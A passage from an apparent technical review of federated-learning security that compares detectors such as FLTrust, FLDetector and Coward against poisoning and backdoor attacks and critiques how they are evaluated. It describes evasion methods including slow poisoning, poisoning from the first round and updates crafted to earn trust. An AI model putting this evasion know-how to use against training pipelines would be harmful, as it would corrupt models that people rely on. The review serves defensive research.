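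The repaired result is correct but narrow. It shows that uniformly random tests can fail to distinguish two particular networks, but real images are far from uniformly random. It also applies only to a defender who looks at just outputs and gradients. Anyone who could read both networks' parameters would see that their thresholds differ.

### Poisoning from the first round

Some attacks affect the model's predictions on inputs that the tester has, but avoid causing a sudden change in the error. Fang and colleagues considered a server that returns to an earlier model when the training error rises unusually. This defense would not have stopped their untargeted attacks, because the attacks poisoned every round from the start and the error still fell until training converged, though not as far as it would have in honest training.

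They also let the server keep the global model with the lowest test error from the whole run. For a neural network trained on MNIST, the attack still raised the final error by 590% under Krum, 100% under the trimmed mean and 83% under the median. To notice such damage, the server would have to know how accurate an honestly trained model should be. It might learn this from an earlier run or from training on trusted data, but not from the current model's history, because all of it is poisoned.

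An attacker can also start later and proceed slowly. Suppose each poisoned round raises the error on one class by 0.2 percentage points, while chance variation has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, as calculated earlier for 1,000 test images per class. No single round looks unusual, but after 50 rounds the error has risen by ten points. BaFFLe compares only successive models, so it would measure 50 small changes. Comparing models 50 rounds apart would make the attack easier to detect, since independent chance variations over that period would have a combined standard deviation of only 4.2 points. But honest training also changes a model over 50 rounds, especially when the clients' data are uneven.

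A backdoor added slowly can work while preserving the model's ordinary accuracy. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025) reports backdoor accuracy above 90% from a gradual attack that keeps the model useful for its main task. With enough rounds, the attack could succeed even when the attacker controlled only 0.1% of the clients. Wang and colleagues found that attacking less often, down to once in 100 rounds, slowed an edge-case backdoor but didn't prevent it.

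### Validators with the attacker's wrong labels

A validator may report truthfully and still mislead the server if its labels are wrong in the same way as the attacker's. This could happen without collusion, for instance if two hospitals buy labels from the same careless supplier.

Suppose an attacker teaches the model to label dogs as cats, and a validator has 30 pictures of dogs, all mislabelled "cat". The clean model recognises 26 of them as dogs, so the validator counts 26 errors. The poisoned model recognises only 10, so the validator counts 10 errors and concludes that the model has improved.

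In FLShield, the poisoned model's loss on "cats" would fall for a validator with the same false labels, and that validator's report would raise the model's score. The server can discard the report as an outlier only if most validators have correct labels. BaFFLe's outlier factor treats a large improvement like a large deterioration, so even a validator with false labels might vote against the model. This protection disappears if the poisoning started in the first round, because the model would then have learned the false labels gradually, without an abrupt change.

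If every tester has the same wrong labels, counting errors can't reveal the attack. Methods that don't use labels might detect it, though label flipping can also evade one of them, REFD.

### Recent attacks on accuracy tests

*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack explicitly designed to pass tests of a model's performance as well as checks on its updates. The attack trains on artificial images so that the model mistakes one class of industrial images for another. It reduced main-task accuracy by less than 8.87%, but a loss close to that limit would be easy to notice. Because the attack targets one class, much of the loss should appear in that class's error rate, which a misclassification-based detector would check.

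A backdoor can reduce accuracy much less. In *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026), ten clients fine-tuned the last layer of an image model to recognise sketches. The backdoor worked on 21.9% of inputs when 30% of the clients were malicious, and on 54.7% when all of them were. Ordinary accuracy fell by at most 0.8 points, or 40 of the 5,000 test images. If all 40 belonged to one of the ten classes, that class's error would rise by eight points and a per-class test should detect it, but if they were spread evenly, each class would have only four more errors. The accuracy test was not very sensitive, though, because nearly 80% of its images had also been used to train the starting model, which may have made the predictions for them unusually stable.

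Other recent attacks adjust to the defence as training proceeds. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) describes an attack that uses feedback from the server's combining rule to balance damaging the model against avoiding detection, and tests it on nine rules designed to resist malicious updates. The results don't show how well the attack works against detectors that use error counts, but a detector that rejects whole rounds also gives attackers feedback, because a client that receives the same global model twice can infer that the server rejected the last round.

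### More varied validators

Wang and colleagues gave some honest clients correctly labelled examples of the rare inputs. In all five tasks, the attack weakened as the honest clients' share of these examples rose from 0% to 50% and then 90%, although it was still fairly strong at 50%. They believe that honest training on such examples erases the backdoor.

The same clients would make good validators, because they could test the model on Southwest planes. A server could therefore choose validators for the variety of their data, as long as it doesn't exclude clients with unusual images from training, which Krum tends to do. It would also need to investigate when a single validator reports several similar errors, because too few validators might have the relevant images to produce five votes. But a malicious validator could then trigger an investigation by itself.

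Kabir and colleagues found that using losses instead of labels can reveal smaller side effects. However, this method reveals nothing about a rare input that no validator has.

### Testing how models respond to unfamiliar images

A server can also test clients on images unrelated to the task. In *BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024), the server plants its own harmless backdoor and checks how each client's training affects it. Li and Dai report that the method consistently outperformed the other defences they tried.

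Suppose the model classifies photographs into the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The server takes 1,000 images of handwritten characters and randomly assigns 100 to each class. It briefly trains the global model to give these labels, then sends it to the clients. Honest training on photographs tends to make the model forget the character labels. A client that plants a backdoor with the target "bird" also teaches the model to label unfamiliar inputs "bird", which helps the model retain that label for the characters assigned to it. The server flags a client if its model still gives the assigned label to more than 95% of the characters in any class.

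This test needs neither the attacker's inputs nor data like the clients' own. However, it can flag honest clients, because neural networks often assign unfamiliar images to an arbitrary class with high confidence. For example, an honest client with many photographs of birds may return a model that labels almost every character "bird", including nearly all of the 100 assigned to birds. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Coward* that some honest models approached or exceeded the 95% limit even when the server had planted nothing. Planting random labels made these false alarms more common.

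Their own method, Coward, reverses the test. The server teaches the model a fixed class for each kind of character, then stamps a trigger on some of the characters and teaches the model to label those "ship". A later backdoor with a different target tends to overwrite this watermark, while honest training mostly preserves it. The server excludes a client if its model labels fewer than 5% of the stamped characters "ship". Three clients might have these results:

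| Client | Characters assigned to "bird" that get that label | BackdoorIndicator | Stamped characters labelled "ship" | Coward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40% | Accepts | 70% | Accepts |
| Honest, many birds | 98% | Flags | 30% | Accepts |
| Malicious, target "bird" | 97% | Flags | 2% | Flags |

In tests on three datasets with a basic backdoor, Coward detected over 95% of malicious models and flagged fewer than 10.5% of honest ones, including when the data were very uneven. BackdoorIndicator detected 93% of malicious models on the most uneven CIFAR-10 data but raised considerably more false alarms. A false positive rate of 10% is still high, since a server with nine honest clients in each round would exclude almost one of them per round on average.

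Coward may also miss an attacker whose target is the same as the watermark's. Li, Gu and colleagues observe that backdoors with the same target tend to preserve each other, and in their main experiments the two targets differed. The server could reduce this risk by secretly changing the watermark class. Both methods require access to each client's model, so they conflict with secure aggregation. Clients also have to trust a server that plants false labels.

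In *Defending the Edge*, Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025) run each client's model on 64 images without planted labels and examine the activity in its hidden layers, along with the size and direction of its update. They argue that malicious models vary less than honest ones because a backdoor has to work reliably over many rounds. With this method, backdoor accuracy averaged about 1.67% on uneven data, and the method still worked when the 64 images did not resemble the clients' data. Counting wrong labels on so few images would be almost useless, since 64 random examples would have a 99.4% chance of missing a backdoor that affects one in 10,000 examples.

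Tests on unfamiliar images are less certain to detect edge-case backdoors. Li, Gu and colleagues explain their method by assuming that the network processes backdoor triggers much like other unfamiliar inputs. But a Southwest plane is still recognisably a plane, so a backdoor for it may interfere less with labels planted on handwritten characters. The researchers also started each attack at round 1,000, so their experiments don't show whether the watermark would expose a client that had poisoned the model from the first round.

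## How these detectors are evaluated

Li, Gu and colleagues judged Coward by how many malicious clients it flagged, while Andreina and colleagues judged BaFFLe by how many poisoned rounds it rejected. Other researchers mainly report how well the attack works on the final model. A detector can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Rounds, clients and the final model

For a detector that accepts or rejects whole rounds, the two basic measures are:

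False negative rate = (poisoned rounds accepted) / (all poisoned rounds)

False positive rate = (clean rounds rejected) / (all clean rounds)

For a detector that flags clients, the same formulas apply to malicious and honest clients. Evaluating the final model requires different measures, such as main accuracy, recall on each class, and attack success rate or backdoor accuracy. These mean little without a reference, such as a model trained without the attackers.

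Suppose that training lasts 1,000 rounds, and that in ten of them a different malicious client tries to plant a backdoor. Three detectors might have these results:

| Detector | Poisoned rounds flagged | Malicious clients identified | Final backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, rejects whole rounds | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2% |
| B, removes single clients | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 95% |
| C, removes single clients | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2% |

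Detector A stops every attack but cannot identify the attackers. B finds nine of the ten attackers, but the one it misses replaces the global model in the last round. C misses nearly every attack, and the final model is clean only because the attacks came early and the backdoors faded. Someone who looked only at final backdoor accuracy would rate C as highly as A. Similarly, in CrowdGuard's tests, the method accepted every malicious model in the first round, but no working backdoor resulted.

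Measuring a backdoor's accuracy only in the final round can also be misleading. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that a backdoor often conflicts with the main task, so its accuracy can fluctuate greatly between rounds. If it alternates between 90% and 10%, the result depends on when training stops. They propose reporting the average and standard deviation over the last tenth of the rounds, which here would be 50% and 40 points. Their printed formula has a small error. In a run of 100 rounds, it adds the accuracies from 11 rounds but divides by ten, so an attack that always worked would score 110%. They also measure main-task accuracy over the same rounds, because an attack that visibly damages the model is not stealthy.

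### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

An operator who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be real. That depends on how common attacks are:

Share of alarms that are real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Here b is the share of rounds that are poisoned, d is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate. Suppose the detector misses nothing and has a false positive rate of 3%, about the same as BaFFLe's:

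| Poisoned rounds per 1,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 3% |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 100 | 100 | 27 | 79% |

The last row resembles BaFFLe's main test, which had three attacks in its last 30 rounds. With one attack in 1,000 rounds, the same detector would discard 30 clean rounds for each poisoned one. For half of its alarms to be real, its false positive rate would have to be 0.1%.

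How much false alarms matter depends on the response to them. If the server only discards each flagged round and continues, losing 30 rounds in 1,000 lengthens training by about 3%, and Möllering found no visible harm from rejecting 8% of clean rounds. But if someone investigates every alarm, nearly all of that work is wasted. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.9% of rounds.

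False alarms also accumulate when the server tests each client separately. If each test wrongly flags an honest client 3% of the time, and the errors are independent, a client that takes part in 50 rounds has a 78% chance of at least one false alarm. A server that permanently excluded clients after one alarm would therefore lose most of its honest clients. Disconnecting clients only after three alarms, as Valadi and colleagues did, would reduce an honest client's chance of being excluded to 19%.

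### How many attacks are behind a reported rate

A detector that catches every attack in a test may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches n independent attacks in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3/n unless n is small. Andreina and colleagues describe three attacks per run and five runs, or 15 attacks, which would allow a true miss rate of 18%. But their results don't fit 15 attacks, because every average miss rate would then be a multiple of one fifteenth, or 6.7%, and several of the reported rates are 10%.

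The standard deviations suggest that each run of the main test counted only two of its three attacks, and the paper does not explain why. One setting has a miss rate of 0.1 ± 0.2, which is the result if one run missed one of two attacks and the other four runs missed none. The main test's other miss rates also fit two attacks per run. The false positive rates on CIFAR-10 with windows of 10 and 20 fit 28 clean rounds per run, which is what remains of the last 30 rounds if two are poisoned. The adaptive test's miss rates of 0.111 and 0.333 equal 1/9 and 3/9, so they probably come from nine attacks.

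| Independent attacks, none missed | Highest compatible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

When BaFFLe detects all ten attacks in a setting, its true miss rate there could still be as high as 26%. Pooling the three ways of dividing the data gives 30 attacks and lowers this limit to 10%, provided the runs were separate.

Attacks in the same run may not be independent, though, because they share a starting model and an attacker. One setting with a window of 30 had a miss rate of 0.6 ± 0.49, which is only possible if the detector missed both attacks in three runs and caught both in the other two. If attacks in a run usually succeed or fail together, each setting has closer to five independent trials than ten.

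The false positive rate is uncertain too. With a window of 20, client voting rejected four of 140 clean rounds (2.9%) in two of the three data splits. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 7%. If one round in 1,000 is an attack, from 1% to 11% of alarms could therefore be real. Readers can check the number of trials only because Andreina and colleagues report standard deviations.

### Easy datasets and convenient attacks

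Most tests use small images in ten classes. Nguyen and colleagues warn that MNIST can make a method seem more widely applicable than it is, because images of the same digit look alike and different digits are easy to tell apart. They rate CIFAR-100 as much harder. It has as many images as CIFAR-10 but splits them into 100 classes, many of which look similar. A validator with 100 images would have about one per class, and the error rate for a class with one image can only be 0% or 100%. BaFFLe's validators would also have to compare 200 error changes instead of 20.

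Researchers usually simulate uneven data by drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls how uneven the mixes are. This doesn't change what the images look like, but real clients may also use different cameras or label their data less carefully. Zhang and colleagues found that current defences mostly address differences in class mix and amount of data, and that other differences need more research. These other differences could be especially important for error-based detectors, because an honest client with an unusual camera may change which images the global model gets wrong.

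A detector's designers usually also choose the attacks used to test it. Huang and colleagues designed REFD against two of their own attacks, and it was weaker against Min-Max, which others designed. The main attack used to test BaFFLe scales up the malicious update. Chen and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker would not do this, because scaling damages ordinary accuracy and because more than half of the industrial platforms they reviewed lack the secure aggregation that would hide the update. An unscaled attack probably changes fewer predictions, so BaFFLe's results may not apply to it.

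Choosing thresholds on the same task used for testing also makes results look better. A detector that misses 20% of attacks whatever its settings has an 11% chance of catching ten out of ten. If its designers try three settings on separate runs and report the best, the chance of a perfect result rises to 29%. They could avoid this by choosing the setting on one set of runs and testing it on new ones, preferably with another dataset and another attack.

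Recent benchmarks fix only some of these problems. Zhang and colleagues criticised researchers for testing defences in isolation, and tested 17 defences against 15 attacks in 2,040 combinations. But they used only MNIST and CIFAR-10, included every client in every round, and judged how well the defences worked only by accuracy and attack success. None of the 17 defences counts wrong labels, although one, DeepSight, compares the models' predicted scores.

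Chen and colleagues used more varied data, including tables and text, and simulated slow devices and lost connections. They selected clients at random, allowed only 1–10% of them to be malicious and prohibited scaling. Under these conditions, the results varied more between datasets, and several attacks that had seemed consistently strong either became less effective or clearly damaged the main task. These results suggest that many detectors have been tested against unrealistically strong attacks, although the study included no defences and so did not measure how well any detector works.

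### How many clients an attacker could control

Kabir and colleagues made 40% of the clients malicious in their main tests, and nine of the 20 clients were malicious in CrowdGuard's main test. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue that such shares are implausible when the clients are phones. Google's Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million devices to control 25% of the clients.

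Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% of devices a realistic upper limit for attackers who poison data. For attackers who manipulate updates directly, their limit is 0.01%, because this requires breaking into each device and avoiding detection by security software. These limits come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from observed attacks. Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000, which would cost $2.5 million to buy at their estimate of $25 per device.

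They tested untargeted attacks at these shares against plain averaging. The table gives the global model's accuracy in percent:

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Manipulated updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (tabular data) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. That seems fair for poisoned data, but losing nine or ten points of accuracy to 0.01% of clients is serious. With simple defences, accuracy fell by less than 1% in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious. The study covers only untargeted attacks, so it does not show that backdoors are harmless at such shares. Neves reported a successful gradual backdoor with 0.1% of clients.

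If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server picks ten per round, one round in 1,000 will include an attacker. Realistic attacker shares can therefore lead to the case in which 97% of alarms are false. A test with 40% malicious clients is unrealistic. The stronger attack causes more errors, which makes it easier to detect, but a detector that compares clients with one another has fewer honest ones for comparison.

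Tests also tend to assume that the attacker can take part in any round it chooses. In BaFFLe's tests, the attacker acted in three particular rounds, but when the server picks ten of 100 clients at random, a given client has a one in 1,000 chance of being picked for all three. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need to control 71 of 100 clients to have at least four among the ten picked in 99% of rounds. A fixed schedule is still a practical way to produce enough attacks to estimate a miss rate, as long as readers don't take the test's attack frequency as realistic.

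Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) dispute the low limits in *XFED*. They note that attackers usually need about 20% of the clients, and argue that malware could infect a significant share of devices without having to coordinate them afterwards. Their example, an attack on a system such as Gboard, is hypothetical. Percentages are less informative in a small federation, where one dishonest hospital among ten is already 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider direct manipulation unlikely in such federations because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software.

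### False alarms for clients with rare data

Unusual data can cause false alarms. For example, FedGT removed honest clients whose skin images biased the model. But that result does not show how often detectors exclude contributions from clients with a rare class.

An average false positive rate can hide this. Suppose one of 100 clients has images of a rare class and takes part in a tenth of the rounds. If the detector rejects 20% of the clean rounds that include this client and 1% of the others, its overall false positive rate is 2.9%, the same as BaFFLe's. In a test with 140 clean rounds, the client would take part in about 14, and the detector would reject about three of them, too few to distinguish the client's rate reliably from the average.

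When a detector flags individual clients, its overall false positive rate can hide large differences between honest clients. If five of 100 honest clients have data from a rare class, and the detector flags 60% of them but only 1% of the rest, the overall rate is only about 4%. The model's final accuracy may not reveal the problem either, because a rare class has little effect on it.

Andreina and colleagues expect some honest validators in every real deployment to misjudge models because of uneven data, but they do not report whether the same clients usually do this. If the same clients usually do, the server could give their votes less weight, but it would then rely less on the clients most likely to notice errors on rare inputs.

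### Text and other tasks without fixed classes

Most tests of error-based detectors use image classification, although the best-known uses of federated learning include predicting the next word someone types on a phone. BaFFLe and FLShield both need a fixed list of classes.

In next-character prediction, the classes are a limited set of characters, so a defender could count how often the model wrongly predicts "e". But Nguyen and colleagues point out that the boundaries between these classes depend on the preceding text. An error on "e" after "th" may therefore have little in common with one after "qu", and a backdoor that affects one phrase could go unnoticed in the total count. Next-word prediction also has far more classes. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, BaFFLe would track 20,000 error rates, and most validators would have no examples of most words.

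When a model writes whole sentences, many different answers can be correct, so a defender cannot just count mismatches with a reference answer. The defender can still measure the loss on a reference text, but that loss also rises when the model gives a higher probability to an equally good wording, and it provides no classes to compare. A defender might group the texts by topic instead, but an attack on one name or product would affect few texts in any group. Results from film reviews or news articles do not show whether a detector works on generated text, because in those tasks the model usually chooses from a few labels.

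### What a sound test would include

A detector's designers should fix its thresholds before someone else chooses the attacks. The attacks should include scaled and unscaled backdoors, label flipping, slow poisoning, poisoning from the first round, and an attacker who knows the detector. Some runs should contain no attack, because a detector that always removes the worst clients will remove honest ones in those runs. At least one dataset should be divided naturally into clients, as FEMNIST is by writer.

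Researchers need separate experiments to measure a detector's miss rate and its false alarm rate. To show with 95% confidence that it misses less than 1% of attacks of a given kind, they need about 300 independent attacks without a miss. To show a false alarm rate below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 clean rounds without a false alarm. Tests of this size are feasible on small models. BaFFLe's runs each lasted 50 rounds, so 300 runs with one attack each would take 15,000 rounds, compared with 10,000 to train the starting model. Using several starting models would make the trials more independent.

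A third experiment should let attackers take part at random. They should make up 0.01% to a few percent of the clients in a federation of phones, or one or two members of a small federation. From the same runs, the researchers should report which rounds and clients the detector flagged and how the final model compares with one from an ideal server that excludes every attacker. They should also report the false positive rate and the final recall separately for clients and classes with little data.

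## How error-based detectors compare with detectors that inspect updates

Each update-based detector assumes that malicious updates differ from honest ones in a particular way, while an error-based detector can catch an attack only if the attack causes the model to make errors on the detector's test examples.

### Krum and the trimmed mean

Krum and the trimmed mean both assume that most clients are honest and that honest clients' updates are close together. With n clients and k expected attackers, Krum adds up the distances from each update to its n − k − 2 nearest neighbours and uses the update with the smallest total as the global update. The trimmed mean drops the k largest and k smallest values of each parameter before averaging the rest.

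Suppose five clients each submit a value for one parameter, and the server expects one attacker. Krum then counts the two nearest neighbours:

| Client | Value | Distance to the two nearest |
|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B, honest | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| C, honest | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| D, honest but unusual | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| E, malicious | 10.0 | 16.9 |

Krum chooses B's value, 1.0. The trimmed mean drops 0.9 and 10.0 and averages the other three values to 1.37, while a plain average would be 3.0. Whatever value E submits, the trimmed mean stays between 1.03 and 1.37. But an attacker can push every parameter towards the edge of its range, and together these small shifts can do serious damage. In tests by Dou and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with 30% of clients malicious, an attack designed for the trimmed mean reduced the model's accuracy from 70% to 23%.

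Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022) write in *FLDetector* that Krum can theoretically tolerate attackers making up just under half of the clients. In practice, a smaller group can defeat it by submitting updates that are close to one another, as in the attack of Fang and colleagues.

Krum also discards useful updates from honest clients. In the example, D's total is more than five times B's, so Krum would not choose D even if there were no attacker. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Krum never selected the honest clients with unusual images, whose examples could have corrected an edge-case backdoor. Using only one client's update per round lowers accuracy even without an attack. In Dou and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the final accuracy was 65% with Krum and 85% with plain averaging.

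### Clustering, clipping and noise

FLAME is designed mainly to defend against backdoors. It first clusters the updates by direction with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without a preset number of groups. It discards the updates outside the main group and clips the rest to a common maximum length. If the limit is 2 and an update has length 8, the server divides every number in it by 4, which leaves its direction unchanged. Finally, the server averages the updates and adds random noise to weaken any remaining backdoor.

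FLAME works if honest updates form one dense group and any malicious updates that get into it are weak enough for clipping and noise to neutralise. Label flipping can violate the first condition. Kabir and colleagues found that HDBSCAN, FLAME's clustering algorithm, could not separate label-flipping clients from honest ones, and they blame this for FLAME's poor results against that attack.

### Agreement with a trusted update

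FLTrust scores each client by comparing its update with a trusted one, which the server makes by training on its own clean data:

Trust score = max(0, cosine similarity of the client's update and the trusted update)

The server rescales every update to the length of the trusted one, then averages them, weighting each by its score. If three clients have cosine similarities of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.3, their updates get weights of two-thirds, one-third and zero.

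FLTrust does not need an honest majority, because attackers cannot outvote the trusted update. Like a server-side error test, it needs labelled data similar to the clients' own. Zhang, Cao and colleagues warn that FLTrust performs poorly when the server's data differ substantially from the clients'.

An attacker can also raise a malicious update's score by pointing it in the trusted reference direction. In the attack tested in *PoCQ*, malicious updates were on average about three times as similar to the reference direction as honest ones, so FLTrust might give them about three times the weight. A backdoored update that mostly improves the ordinary task may also score well.

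### Consistency over time

FLDetector compares each client with its own past. When the global model moves, an honest client's gradient changes in a way the server can estimate:

Predicted update = client's last update + H × (current global model − previous global model)

Here an update is the gradient itself, and H, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how gradients change as the model moves. The server estimates one H for all clients from the last ten rounds. Suppose the model has one parameter, H is 2 and the global model has moved by −0.5, so the server expects every client's update to change by −1:

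| Client | Last update | Prediction | New update | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Reverses the sign | −4.0 | −5.0 | −3.1 | 1.9 |
| Multiplies its update by ten | 40.0 | 39.0 | 31.0 | 8.0 |
| Trains normally on flipped labels | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The server divides each client's distance by the sum of all clients' distances and averages the result over ten rounds to get a score for each client. If the scores form more than one group, the server splits the clients into two groups, removes the group with the higher scores and restarts training.

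The last row shows a likely blind spot. The prediction follows from calculus and holds for any fixed dataset, whether or not its labels are correct. A client that flips labels and then trains exactly as instructed should therefore look as consistent as an honest one. Zhang, Cao and colleagues prove that malicious clients have higher expected scores, but their proof covers only attackers who reverse the sign of their updates and assumes that all clients have similar data. Their experiments did not include label flipping.

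FLDetector was very effective against the attacks it was tested on. On FEMNIST, with 28% of clients malicious, it found every malicious client under four attacks and four combining rules, and wrongly flagged between 0% and 20% of the honest ones. One attack, A Little Is Enough, keeps malicious updates within ranges that robust combining rules accept. Against this attack, a server that averaged the updates and scored clients only by the length of their updates flagged 93% of the honest clients and none of the malicious ones. With FLDetector's predictions, it flagged all the malicious clients and 10% of the honest ones.

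Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues use a similar idea in FLANDERS, a filter described in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*. Each round, the server arranges all the clients' models into a table. It forecasts the next table from the previous ones and treats models far from the forecast as suspicious. The forecast also accounts for relationships between clients. Gabrielli and colleagues report that the filter can work even when most clients are malicious, but they designed it only for untargeted attacks.

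A test of the underlying assumption tracked one honest and one malicious client on MNIST for 50 rounds. Under each of four attacks, the honest client's successive models were more predictable than the malicious client's, and even the weakest result had a probability below one in 10,000 of arising by chance. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because neighbouring comparisons share a model and are not independent. The test also provides no evidence about an attacker who trains consistently on false labels.

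### Using a few trusted clients

Attackers can behave honestly in some rounds to earn trust, so the number of malicious updates may vary from round to round. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, address this with a method that does not need to know the number of attackers. Instead, it needs at least two clients that the server knows to be honest. Each round has four steps:

1. The server finds the two directions in which the updates differ most and reduces each update to two numbers, its position along each direction.
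2. It uses the distance between two trusted clients to decide how close neighbours should be, then clusters the updates.
3. A small generator model makes artificial points near the edge of the honest cluster, to connect it to honest updates that lie further out.
4. The server clusters the real and artificial points together and averages the real updates in the honest cluster.

Suppose two points are neighbours only if they are within 1.0 of each other. If the honest cluster ends at 3.0 and an unusual honest update is at 4.6, the gap of 1.6 is too large to connect them. An artificial point at 3.8 is within 0.8 of both, so it connects them. A malicious update at 9.0 would remain outside, but one at 4.6 would also join the cluster.

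Zhang, Yang and colleagues report better results than existing methods on two image datasets and a news recommendation dataset, with both low and high shares of attackers. They consider only clients that alter their updates, not clients that poison their data. Reducing millions of parameters to two numbers could also hide an attack. If honest clients have very different data, those differences may determine both directions, and a small malicious change in another direction would not show up in either number.

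### FLShield's comparison

Some of the most direct evidence comes from Kabir and colleagues, who compared FLShield with four defences that combine or filter updates. The table shows the percentage of source-class images that the final model labelled correctly after label flipping, so higher is better. As in their main tests, 40% of the clients were malicious:

| Defence | Fashion-MNIST | E-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | LOAN |
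|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 36.9 | 64.4 | 50.7 | 47.6 |
| RFA | 26.9 | 77.8 | 52.8 | 32.9 |
| Adaptive federated averaging | 36.9 | 58.1 | 48.6 | 37.8 |
| FLAME | 42.0 | 78.2 | 48.9 | 82.2 |
| FLTrust | 59.7 | 98.7 | 57.2 | 89.1 |
| FLShield, cluster version | 84.0 | 99.3 | 81.1 | 97.4 |
| FLShield, one-to-one version | 81.0 | 99.1 | 83.6 | 97.7 |

FLShield had the best result on every dataset, but its lead over FLTrust ranged from less than a point on E-MNIST to more than 20 points on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, FLAME and FLTrust did little to protect the source class and lowered main accuracy to about 73% or 74%, compared with 76% under plain averaging.

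The gap was much smaller for the distributed backdoor. Here the figures are backdoor accuracy in percent, so lower is better:

| Defence | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 56.2 | 66.3 |
| RFA | 91.4 | 6.1 |
| Adaptive federated averaging | 53.8 | 68.6 |
| FLAME | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| FLTrust | 6.5 | 20.2 |
| FLShield, cluster version | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| FLShield, one-to-one version | 5.1 | 1.7 |

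Backdoor accuracy with an ideal server was about 3% on both datasets, and FLAME came within about three points of that. RFA strengthened the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST but nearly eliminated it on CIFAR-10, so the ranking of the update-based defences depends on the dataset.

Kabir and colleagues also tested FLShield against an edge-case backdoor. On CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy was 85.7% with plain averaging, 9.2% with the cluster version of FLShield, 7.7% with the one-to-one version, and 8.7% with the ideal server. Wang and colleagues had found that carefully tuned edge-case attacks could get past Krum and RFA. FLShield's result suggests that such attacks can still raise the loss on ordinary images enough for validators to notice, at least when many clients are malicious. A single, carefully tuned attacker might raise it less.

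### SafeFL's comparison

Dou and colleagues compared SafeFL with seven other detectors. Besides FLAME, FLTrust and FLDetector, they included FreqFed, which analyses updates by frequency, and FedREDefense, which checks how well the server can reconstruct each update. The other two, DeepSight and BackdoorIndicator, also examine the models' outputs. The table gives the share of clients that each detector classified correctly on CIFAR-10, with 30% of clients malicious in every column except the first:

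| Detector | No attack | Untargeted | Scaled backdoor | Distributed backdoor | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| FLDetector | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| FLTrust | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| FreqFed | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| FedREDefense | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| DeepSight | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
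| BackdoorIndicator | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| SafeFL, clustering version | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

A detector that never flagged anyone would score 0.70 in the last four columns. FLTrust did no better than that against the adaptive attack, and BackdoorIndicator, which its designers built only for backdoors, barely did better against the untargeted attack. SafeFL had the best score in every column, though FLDetector matched it against the scaled backdoor and BackdoorIndicator matched it against the distributed backdoor.

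The detectors differ less in the quality of the final model. Under the scaled backdoor, FLAME classified 84% of clients correctly and SafeFL 100%, but both final models had a main accuracy of 79% and a backdoor accuracy of 3%. FLAME mostly erred by excluding honest clients, and the remaining 80% or so were apparently enough to train a good model. Excluding honest clients may do more harm over a whole run without attacks. In that setting, FLAME flagged 43% of clients and its model was 72% accurate, compared with 84% for SafeFL, though FLAME's added noise may have contributed to the gap. Under the adaptive attack, accuracy was 59% with FLAME and 80% with SafeFL.

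Dou and colleagues' conclusion that DeepSight often misclassified honest clients needs correcting. They reported a false positive rate of 45% when an untargeted attack and a distributed backdoor took place together. As with SafeFL's own results, the overall accuracy fits only if the false positive and false negative rates are swapped. DeepSight would then have missed 45% of the malicious clients and flagged 16% of the honest ones.

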